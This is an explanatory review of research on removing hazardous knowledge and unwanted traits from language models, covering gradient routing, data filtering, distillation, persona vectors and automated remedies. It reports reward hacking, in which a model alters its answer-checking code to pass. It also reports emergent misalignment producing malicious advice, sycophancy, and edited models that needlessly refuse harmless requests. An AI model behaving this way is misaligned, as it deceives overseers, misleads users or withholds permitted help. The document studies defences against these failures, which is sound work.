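The second row of the table shows that the removal reached beyond the 20 routed tokens. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption and suggest that it happens in three stages. Routing first creates neurons in the chosen region that are useful for the whole subject. Those neurons are then active on unlabelled text about the subject and help to predict it. This leaves less error for the other weights to learn from, so they don't develop the same knowledge.

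Suppose the reserved neurons raise the probability p of the right word in an unlabelled sentence about viruses from 0.1 to 0.8. The gradient on that word's logit is proportional to 1 − p, which falls from 0.9 to 0.2, so the rest of the network receives less than a quarter of the original gradient from that logit.

In another test, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream. The words most closely aligned with that entry after training included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed.

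Absorption seems to require that the reserved region stay active on unlabelled text. DEMix, an older design, gives each subject its own feed-forward blocks and runs only one subject's blocks at a time. Deleting its forest blocks made the model better at forest stories unless every forest story had been labelled. The other blocks had been trained on the unlabelled forest stories, and on far more text overall than the forest blocks.

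### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, revised the method so that the model also practises working without the reserved weights. They call the new version selective gradient masking, and it treats three kinds of training text differently:

| Training text | Parts that run | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | All | Reserved weights only |
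| Unlabelled | All | All |
| Labelled as harmless | All but the reserved weights | All but the reserved weights |

The method computes every gradient in full, then discards those for the weights that should not learn. The earlier version blocks gradients as they pass back through the network, which also distorts the gradients of other weights. It also lets some knowledge spread beyond the weights meant to hold it, because the matrices that write to the residual stream can still learn from the unwanted text.

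To measure the effect of missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward neurons in each layer for Spanish, then deleted them after training. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Dividing 965,000 by 144 million gives about 0.007, which they call the leakage. With data filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights.

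The gradients partly support absorption. Unlabelled Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more than English text did. But it changed the other weights almost as much as English did, so the size of the updates doesn't fully explain why so little Spanish remained.

The more realistic test trained a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, 3.7% of which came from articles labelled as biology. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with a weak filter, which left out those articles, and a strict filter, which also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They converted each loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 95% means an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 95% less training.

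| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models improved on general topics because they were trained with the same total compute but on less biology. Masking required 5% more training compute, although the paper also gives this figure as 6%.

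Shilov and colleagues conclude that masking offers the best trade-off because it left less biology than either filter at any given loss on other subjects. But to compare the methods at equal loss, they had to use filtered models from before the end of training. Among the finished models, the weak filter harmed neighbouring subjects much less than masking, and it improved general knowledge. Whether masking is better depends on how much the last few percentage points of removal matter. A penalty of 95% leaves the biology that an ordinary model learns in the first 5% of its training, while a penalty of 99% leaves what it learns in the first 1%.

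The weak filter also gives an estimate of what a model loses when knowledge is actually missing, which unlearning methods can't provide because they may only hide knowledge. Keeping a model from learning most of its biology reduced its knowledge of neighbouring fields by as much as cutting training compute by about 7%. The loss would probably have been larger if the filter had also removed the biology in other articles.

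To test relearning, Shilov and colleagues trained all the weights on a mixture of biology and other text until the model was as good at biology as the unfiltered one. This took 13 million biology tokens after RMU, 85 million after weak filtering, and 92 million after either strict filtering or masking. General damage to the model might have partly explained the slow relearning, so they repeated the test, comparing masking with filtered models that had the same loss on general topics. The masked model then took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one, but its biology loss fell faster at first, so some of the knowledge may have been only superficially removed.

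Ablated and intact versions of the same model could serve different users, but the standard settings don't produce a good intact version. A model trained with those settings had an 85% penalty on biology even before deletion, because so few weights had been allowed to learn it. With looser masking and more reserved neurons, the penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% after.

These models were too small to give useful scores on tests such as WMDP, so all the results are losses on text.

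### Larger models in 2026

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on models with up to 5 billion weights. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every feed-forward block. Training on text about one of those subjects always updates the matching module but only sometimes updates the shared weights. During training on ordinary text, a randomly chosen module is sometimes active, so the shared weights learn to work with or without it. The developer can later switch on any combination of modules.

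They report each result as a compute ratio, the share of ordinary training compute that would give the same loss, so a ratio of 0.95 means a penalty of 5%. For a small model trained on children's stories, the ratio on retained topics was 0.95 with GRAM and 0.96 for models trained separately on filtered data. On one deleted topic, stories about deadlines, it was 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering. The ratios stayed this high after removal presumably because the models learn most of the same language from other stories.

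GRAM was tested on a model with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and 160 million tokens on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. It removed the targeted capabilities and kept the others as well as filtering the training data did. Further training was less effective at restoring what GRAM had removed than what had been unlearned from a finished model. When the labels were incomplete, GRAM removed far more than filtering did. In models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering. The effect of filtering on the removed subjects grew with model size, while other subjects lost little.

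The relearning test was mild, using about half a million tokens, whereas Shilov and colleagues needed tens of millions to restore biology knowledge after filtering or masking. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the knowledge. In a summary of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, they call the research preliminary and note that Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not applied the method to its production models.

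### Leaving the data out

Filtering is simpler, and researchers have tested it on a larger model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They filtered the text in two stages:

1. A language model listed technical terms from papers on hazardous biology. Any document with at least two of these terms went to the second stage, and the rest, more than 90%, stayed in the training data.
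2. A small classifier, trained partly on documents that experts had labelled, judged whether each remaining document was hazardous.

The strong filter omitted the second stage and removed every document that the word list caught, which came to 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of a final set of higher-quality text. The weak filter used the classifier on the final set and removed 5.0% of it. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model.

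The unfiltered model scored about 50% on the WMDP biology test. Filtering reduced hazardous knowledge about as well as the best safeguards added after training, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, more than ten times as much as models with the other safeguards. The filter's word list came from a collection of papers published alongside WMDP, so the filter may suit that test particularly well.

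Filtering doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information that a user puts in the prompt or that the model finds with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breakers, which scramble the model's internal state when it processes hazardous text, helped prevent this. No combination of defences they tested withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the information. Shilov and colleagues expect masking to have the same weakness as filtering, since a model can still use information it is given after its own knowledge has been deleted.

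Filters also remove harmless text. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* had a precision of 44% when set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, so more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. "No loss in unrelated abilities" doesn't rule out losses in ordinary biology, and the strict filter's 67% penalty on neighbouring subjects shows how large such losses can be.

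On this evidence, filtering is the better choice for a developer who needs one safe model and has good labels, because it has no masking penalty. Routing is better when labels are incomplete or different users need different versions. Anthropic's example of the second case is a vetted laboratory that needs advanced virology capabilities. With filtering, the developer would have to train a separate model for that laboratory, which is prohibitively expensive at the largest scale.

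### Training a copy on an unlearned model's outputs

A developer can also use unlearning to suppress a capability in a finished model and then train a second model, the student, to imitate the first one's outputs, which is called distillation. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that a student with random starting weights learned the desired behaviour but not the unwanted capability. Knowledge that the first model still holds but no longer expresses has little effect on its outputs, so the student has little chance to learn it.

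The student's starting point matters. Lee and colleagues also took a student that already had the unwanted knowledge and trained it to imitate a model that had never seen the unwanted data. The student's outputs became nearly ideal, but a few steps of further training brought the capability back. Training on even perfect target outputs therefore doesn't erase what is already in the weights.

A student model trained from scratch has to relearn everything else, which takes a lot of compute. Lee and colleagues' method, UNDO, needs less because it starts from a copy of the unlearned model with random noise added to its weights. The noise damages both hidden knowledge and useful abilities, and distillation then restores what the unlearned model still expresses. More noise should make the removal harder to reverse but leave more to restore, so a developer can trade compute for robustness. UNDO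 also made unlearning more robust on the WMDP benchmark.

Distillation can't recover abilities that the unlearning step destroyed. If RMU has left a model unable to discuss laboratory safety, a student distilled from it will be unable to as well. Distillation makes a removal more durable, but the developer must still choose an unlearning method that does little damage to other abilities.

### Labels, lists and finished models

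Gradient routing needs some labels before training starts. Absorption reduces the number required, but most tests removed labels at random, whereas real labelling errors follow patterns. A labeller might miss every document in one language, or all the research that uses unfamiliar terms. If the labelled examples differ too much from the missed ones, the reserved weights may not absorb the missed ones. The Wikipedia test is more reassuring because its errors came from a real classifier, though that classifier was sorting broad topics.

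A developer must also list the unwanted capabilities in advance. Roland and colleagues showed that the list can be fairly long. With 20 topics instead of four, their small model still separated retained topics from deleted ones, although deletion became somewhat less complete. *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) avoids a fixed list by grouping the training text by meaning, without labels, and using gradient routing with separate blocks of weights. This could help if a subject later turns out to be dangerous. The method seems less suited to removing deception or flattery, which can occur in text on any subject.

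*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) partly answers the remaining objection, that routing can't help with a model that is already trained. The method freezes the trained model and adds two sets of new neurons, one to keep and one to delete. Further training can then add skills, and the second set is meant to collect any unwanted behaviours the model learns.

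Ward and colleagues tested this on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers didn't intend. Qwen3-8B had to solve arithmetic puzzles and return both its answer and the code that checked it, so it could cheat by altering the check. An automatic monitor could detect only one type of cheating, replacing the check with one that always passes. When they penalised this type, the model stopped using it but removed one of the puzzle's rules from the check in about 26% of its answers.

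With routing, flagged answers trained only the neurons marked for deletion. The model cheated in up to 38% of its answers before deletion and 1.6% after, compared with 4.7% before this training began. It also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than it had before the training. When both sets of neurons learned from everything, deleting one set still left cheating at about 22%, so the routing was responsible for most of the reduction in cheating.

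Absorption probably contributed little to this success. The model could already earn full reward with the type of cheating the monitor detected, so discovering other types would not have increased its reward. Ward and colleagues describe their evidence for absorption as weak, and in exploratory tests the gradients did not separate as clearly as Shilov and colleagues had found. The method also often left the model worse at the intended task than penalising flagged answers did, possibly because the neurons marked for deletion had learned part of the useful skill.

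In a larger test, researchers trained Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at programming tasks, half of which involved cheating. When a prompt told the finished models to cheat, the routed model never did, while the original model and one trained only on honest attempts each cheated about 30% of the time. Without that prompt, routing had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training run. The original weights stayed frozen, so they kept any knowledge of how to cheat that they already contained. Routing can keep a finished model from acquiring new unwanted behaviours, but removing what it learned in its original training still requires unlearning, with distillation if the removal has to last.

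## Sycophancy and other character traits

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth. Researchers can collect text about a fact or a skill and test what remains after removing it, but sycophancy is not tied to a subject. It can affect a model's answer about a medical symptom, a historical date or the quality of a user's poem, so no forget set covers every situation in which it might appear. The harmless behaviours closest to it are agreeing with a user who is right and admitting a real mistake. A model that never gave way to users would pass a crude test for sycophancy, but it would be a worse assistant because it would lose these behaviours too.

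Training can also produce a bad trait by accident. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers with hidden security flaws, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with incorrect advice on everyday subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After training on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

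One explanation for emergent misalignment is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from human text, some of them malicious. A malicious character is more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens that character, which then affects answers on every subject. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found support for this in four open models. They traced the features that controlled misalignment to web pages about villains, domination and harm.

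### Persona vectors

Toxic language turned out to depend on small changes in very many neurons, and a trait that affects every answer is probably spread at least as widely. Most methods therefore work on directions instead of single neurons. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2025. Their persona vector is a direction in the residual stream that represents one trait. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, computed one for "evil" in three steps:

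1. Ask the model each question twice, once with an instruction to be evil and once with an instruction to be helpful.
2. Keep the questions for which another model judges that both instructions worked.
3. Average the internal states at one layer over all the tokens of each answer, then over the answers of each kind, and subtract:

e = (average state in evil answers) − (average state in helpful answers).

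To suppress the trait at run time, a developer replaces every state x at that layer with x − αe, where α sets the strength. This shifts every state by the same amount, even in answers that showed no sign of the trait, whereas ablation sets each state's component along e to 0. If e has length one and α is 3, subtraction changes components of 5 and 1 to 2 and −2.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested subtracting vectors for sycophancy and for hallucination (making things up) in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models. The original models scored between 4% and 34% on these traits, and subtraction brought every score below 6%. Coherence, a judge's rating of how sensible the text is, stayed above 89% in five of the six cases. In the sixth, hallucination in Llama, it fell to 40% at full strength, so broken text may partly explain the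 low trait score. As with other run-time methods, anyone who has the weights can leave out the subtraction.

### Adding the trait during training

A developer can also use the same vector to prevent a trait, by adding it during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. Suppose the model's state starts with a component of 0 along e, and the training data fit best when that component is 4. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce the 4. If the developer adds 4 at every token, the weights don't have to produce any of it, and the component returns to 0 when the developer removes the vector. If the developer adds only 3, fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce the remaining 1.

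Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, then compared several defences. One was a KL penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. Another put instructions to be evil in the prompt during training. A third mixed in 5% of good examples, chosen because deliberately misaligned models predicted them much worse than the original model did. These are averages over the four datasets, calculated from the paper's results:

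| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions (%) | Incoherent answers to general questions (%) | Bad answers in the trained subject (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| Evil vector added | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| Evil instructions in the prompt | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 |
| Selected good examples | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |

The last column measures whether the model still learned what it was trained to do, so a higher figure is better even though the trained behaviour is bad. The vector, the KL penalty and the selected examples all removed more than 90% of the broad misalignment, so their side effects can be compared. Only the selected examples left learning intact, but they also made incoherent answers more common.

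The vector did better on harmless tasks. Qwen2.5-7B learned to answer questions in Faroese slightly better with it (48.8%) than without it (41.6%). The KL penalty did not hurt the Faroese score, but it stopped the model from learning arithmetic with redefined symbols, where accuracy stayed at 0% to 1% instead of reaching 30% or more. Divergence from the original model predicted forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, but penalizing divergence also prevents a model from learning new tasks that require it.

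The vector failed badly in reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised a smaller Qwen model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66.3% to 90.7%, but training with the evil vector left it at 66.0% when the vector was weak and 38.3% when it was strong. The vector probably degrades the answers that the model generates and then learns from.

Prevention is also much weaker when the training data show the trait directly. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned their three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, which raised the trait scores to 89–100%. Adding the hallucination vector at the highest strength they tried still left hallucination scores at 70% or more in every model. Every example in their data taught the trait itself, whereas in Kaczér and colleagues' data evil was a side effect of learning bad advice. The strengths used in the two studies are not comparable either, so a stronger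 vector might have done more.

Tang and colleagues report that Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, recommend adding the vector during training because it preserves MMLU accuracy. Tang and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. As the strength rose, MMLU changed by no more than 2.1 points, staying within 69.6–70.3% in Qwen2.5-7B, 74.7–76.2% in Qwen2.5-14B and 58.0–62.9% in Llama. They did not measure MMLU when subtracting the vector at run time, so their results don't show which use preserves accuracy better.

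Refusal changed greatly even though MMLU scores stayed stable. The hallucination vector cut the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B carried out from 72.3% to 4.4%. Most of that drop came at strengths that left hallucination above 96%, so the vector affected refusal more than it affected hallucination, its target. Fine-tuning on hallucinated answers had apparently weakened refusal, and the vector may have mostly undone that damage. The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. In Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one test, while harmfulness fell from 67% to 61% on another. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, so the smaller changes could be noise.

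### Ablating a direction during training

In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues proposed a related method called concept ablation fine-tuning. The developer picks directions that represent unwanted concepts and ablates them throughout fine-tuning by projecting them out of the model's internal states. The later layers receive nothing along an ablated direction r, so the model can't reduce its training loss by writing more there. The error signal passes back through the same projection and also loses its component along r. If the signal is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), the weights just before the projection receive (0, 4), which doesn't move them towards the concept. The developer removes the projection after training.

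Adding a vector during training supplies the trait needed to fit the data, which reduces the pressure on the weights to produce it. Ablation removes the trait even though fitting the data still requires it, so training may produce the same behaviour in another way.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) offers some evidence of such rerouting. Its method finds a small set of features that control the misbehaviour and, instead of ablating them, penalises any strengthening of them during fine-tuning. This reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six subject areas, with no loss of performance on the task being trained. The misalignment came back under prolonged fine-tuning, apparently through other features or layers.

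Tests of this kind need a control, because features overlap and projecting out any handful of directions might disturb a model enough to change its behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore compares its persona directions with the same number of random ones. It also extracts the persona directions before any misaligned model exists, which makes it harder to dismiss them as a by-product of the misalignment.

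### Tuning a few attention heads

*From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) took an earlier approach, locating the parts of a model responsible for sycophancy and training only those. Before this training, when a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Llama-2-13B wrongly admitted a mistake on 99.9% of questions and switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 81.1%.

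Researchers looked for the attention heads involved by replacing each head's output with its output on a prompt in which the user agreed, then measuring how much less the model favoured "Apologies" over "Yes". About 4% of the heads had a noticeable effect. Ablating the top heads, by setting their outputs to an average, cut the rate of apologies from 100% to 18%. Accuracy after the user challenged an answer rose only from 30% to at most 44%, so a model that stops apologising doesn't always keep the right answer.

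Pinpoint tuning trains those heads and freezes everything else. The training examples show an assistant that keeps its right answers and corrects its wrong ones. These are results for Llama-2-13B, where truthfulness is the share of right answers that survive the challenge:

| Version | Truthfulness (%) | GSM8K (%) | HumanEval (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.9 | 33.9 | 23.2 | 52.4 |
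| Full fine-tuning | 84.1 | 25.3 | 18.3 | 52.4 |
| Pinpoint tuning, 64 heads | 86.7 | 35.5 | 20.7 | 52.6 |

Full fine-tuning and pinpoint tuning both removed most of the model's caving to users, so their side effects can be compared fairly. Full fine-tuning lowered the mathematics score by 8.6 points, while pinpoint tuning did not lower it. MMLU scores showed none of this loss. The KL divergence from the original model on web text was about 18 times larger after full fine-tuning than after pinpoint tuning, consistent with the link between divergence and forgetting.

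Finding the right heads explains only part of this. Training 64 random heads gave a truthfulness of 74.1%, so the choice of heads improved removal. But LoRA, which trains small low-rank updates across the network, also avoided the loss, scoring 37.9% on GSM8K and 79.7% on truthfulness. Changing few weights doesn't prevent the loss by itself. When Chen and colleagues kept a random 1.3% of the changes from full fine-tuning and multiplied them by about 78 to compensate, GSM8K was still only 26.9%. The abilities seem to survive when training changes the model's behaviour only a little, whichever weights it updates.

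The training also failed to remove sycophancy in general. On a separate set of questions about philosophy, politics and language research, the original model chose the answer that matched the user's stated view 83.5% of the time. This fell only to 81.3% after pinpoint tuning and 80.7% after full fine-tuning. The model had learned to resist one kind of challenge, on question types similar to its training data.

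### Reversing emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can remove emergent misalignment as easily as it produces it. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, then fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code. The share of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous case. The same number of training steps on correct health advice reduced the share to 0.5%, even though the advice was unrelated to code.

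The reversal was less complete on a wider set of tests, where some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps. The model trained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Good data from another subject apparently suppressed the broad trait but left more of the narrow habit of writing insecure code that had produced it.

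A model can have a misalignment score of zero and still be changed internally. Using a sparse autoencoder, Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature and could increase or decrease misalignment by steering the model along its direction. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, this feature became more active while the misalignment score stayed at zero. Measuring the feature after the reversal would therefore be a stricter test than asking the model questions. Wang and colleagues also warn against assuming that light fine-tuning would fix other kinds of misalignment.

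Stopping training earlier may avoid the problem. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models master the narrow task before they become misaligned, and that early stopping usually prevents the misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance. It found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, and mainly in very large ones. But Kaczér and colleagues produced misalignment rates of 20% to 26% in a model with 7 billion weights by training it on bad advice, compared with 4% for insecure code, so the training data evidently matter as well as the model's size.

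### Automated search for remedies

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for remedies for ten alignment failures. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, proposed training methods, tried each on a small open model for about 30 minutes, and built on whatever scored best. They could not copy answers from a stronger model. The targets were sycophancy, deception, hallucination, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking, hidden uncertainty, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and obedience to instructions planted in documents.

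All ten behaviours improved, but none disappeared. The score for each test is the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closes, so a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as 50%. The overall score is the geometric mean of the test scores, so it is zero if any test fails to improve. The best method closed 82% of the gap for deception but only 26% for sycophancy. The gains carried over to a test the agents had never seen, and mostly carried over to open-ended conversations in which another model tried to provoke the failure.

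Nearly all the remedies were forms of further training. Of 1,601 proposals, 56% used supervised fine-tuning and 28% used preference optimisation such as DPO. Across all proposals, 63% added a term or data to preserve other abilities. The best remedy for sycophancy used a trait direction to steer a copy of the model away from sycophancy, and trained the model to match that copy's outputs. When the agents could use only plain supervised fine-tuning, on any data, they closed 4.5% of the gap. Adding a KL term that trained the model to match a frozen copy raised this to 18.7%, although each figure comes from a single search.

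Optimising for one test did not remove the underlying failure. A search that used a single test of planted instructions closed 70.9% of the gap on that test but only 2.0% on a second, and it widened the gap on a third by 11.9%. Pinpoint tuning had the same weakness.

The capability check used 300 questions from MMLU, 200 from GSM8K, and 200 from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions about format. A method failed only if the 95% confidence interval for the edited model's score lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 questions, each interval extends roughly 5 to 7 points each way, so a method could lower the score by 11 points or more and still pass.

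The winning methods used much of that allowance. IFEval scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five of them, and GSM8K scores fell by 10 points for reward hacking. If instruction-following had not changed, the chance of all ten IFEval scores falling would be about one in a thousand, though the cases are not fully independent because some share an original model. Chen and colleagues describe general capability as "largely" preserved, which fits the MMLU results better than the IFEval results.

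On larger models, the main side effect was more frequent refusal of harmless requests. The agents spent a week on GLM-4-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. This time the check also rejected any model that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original, and 69 of the 73 rejected models failed on this criterion. The best method to pass scored 21.6 on the combined measure, and one that failed scored 48.0. The failed method had raised the rating for needless refusal from 1.01 to 1.87 on a scale from 1 to 10, which some developers might accept in return for the higher score. A multiple-choice test such as MMLU would not have detected the increase in refusals.
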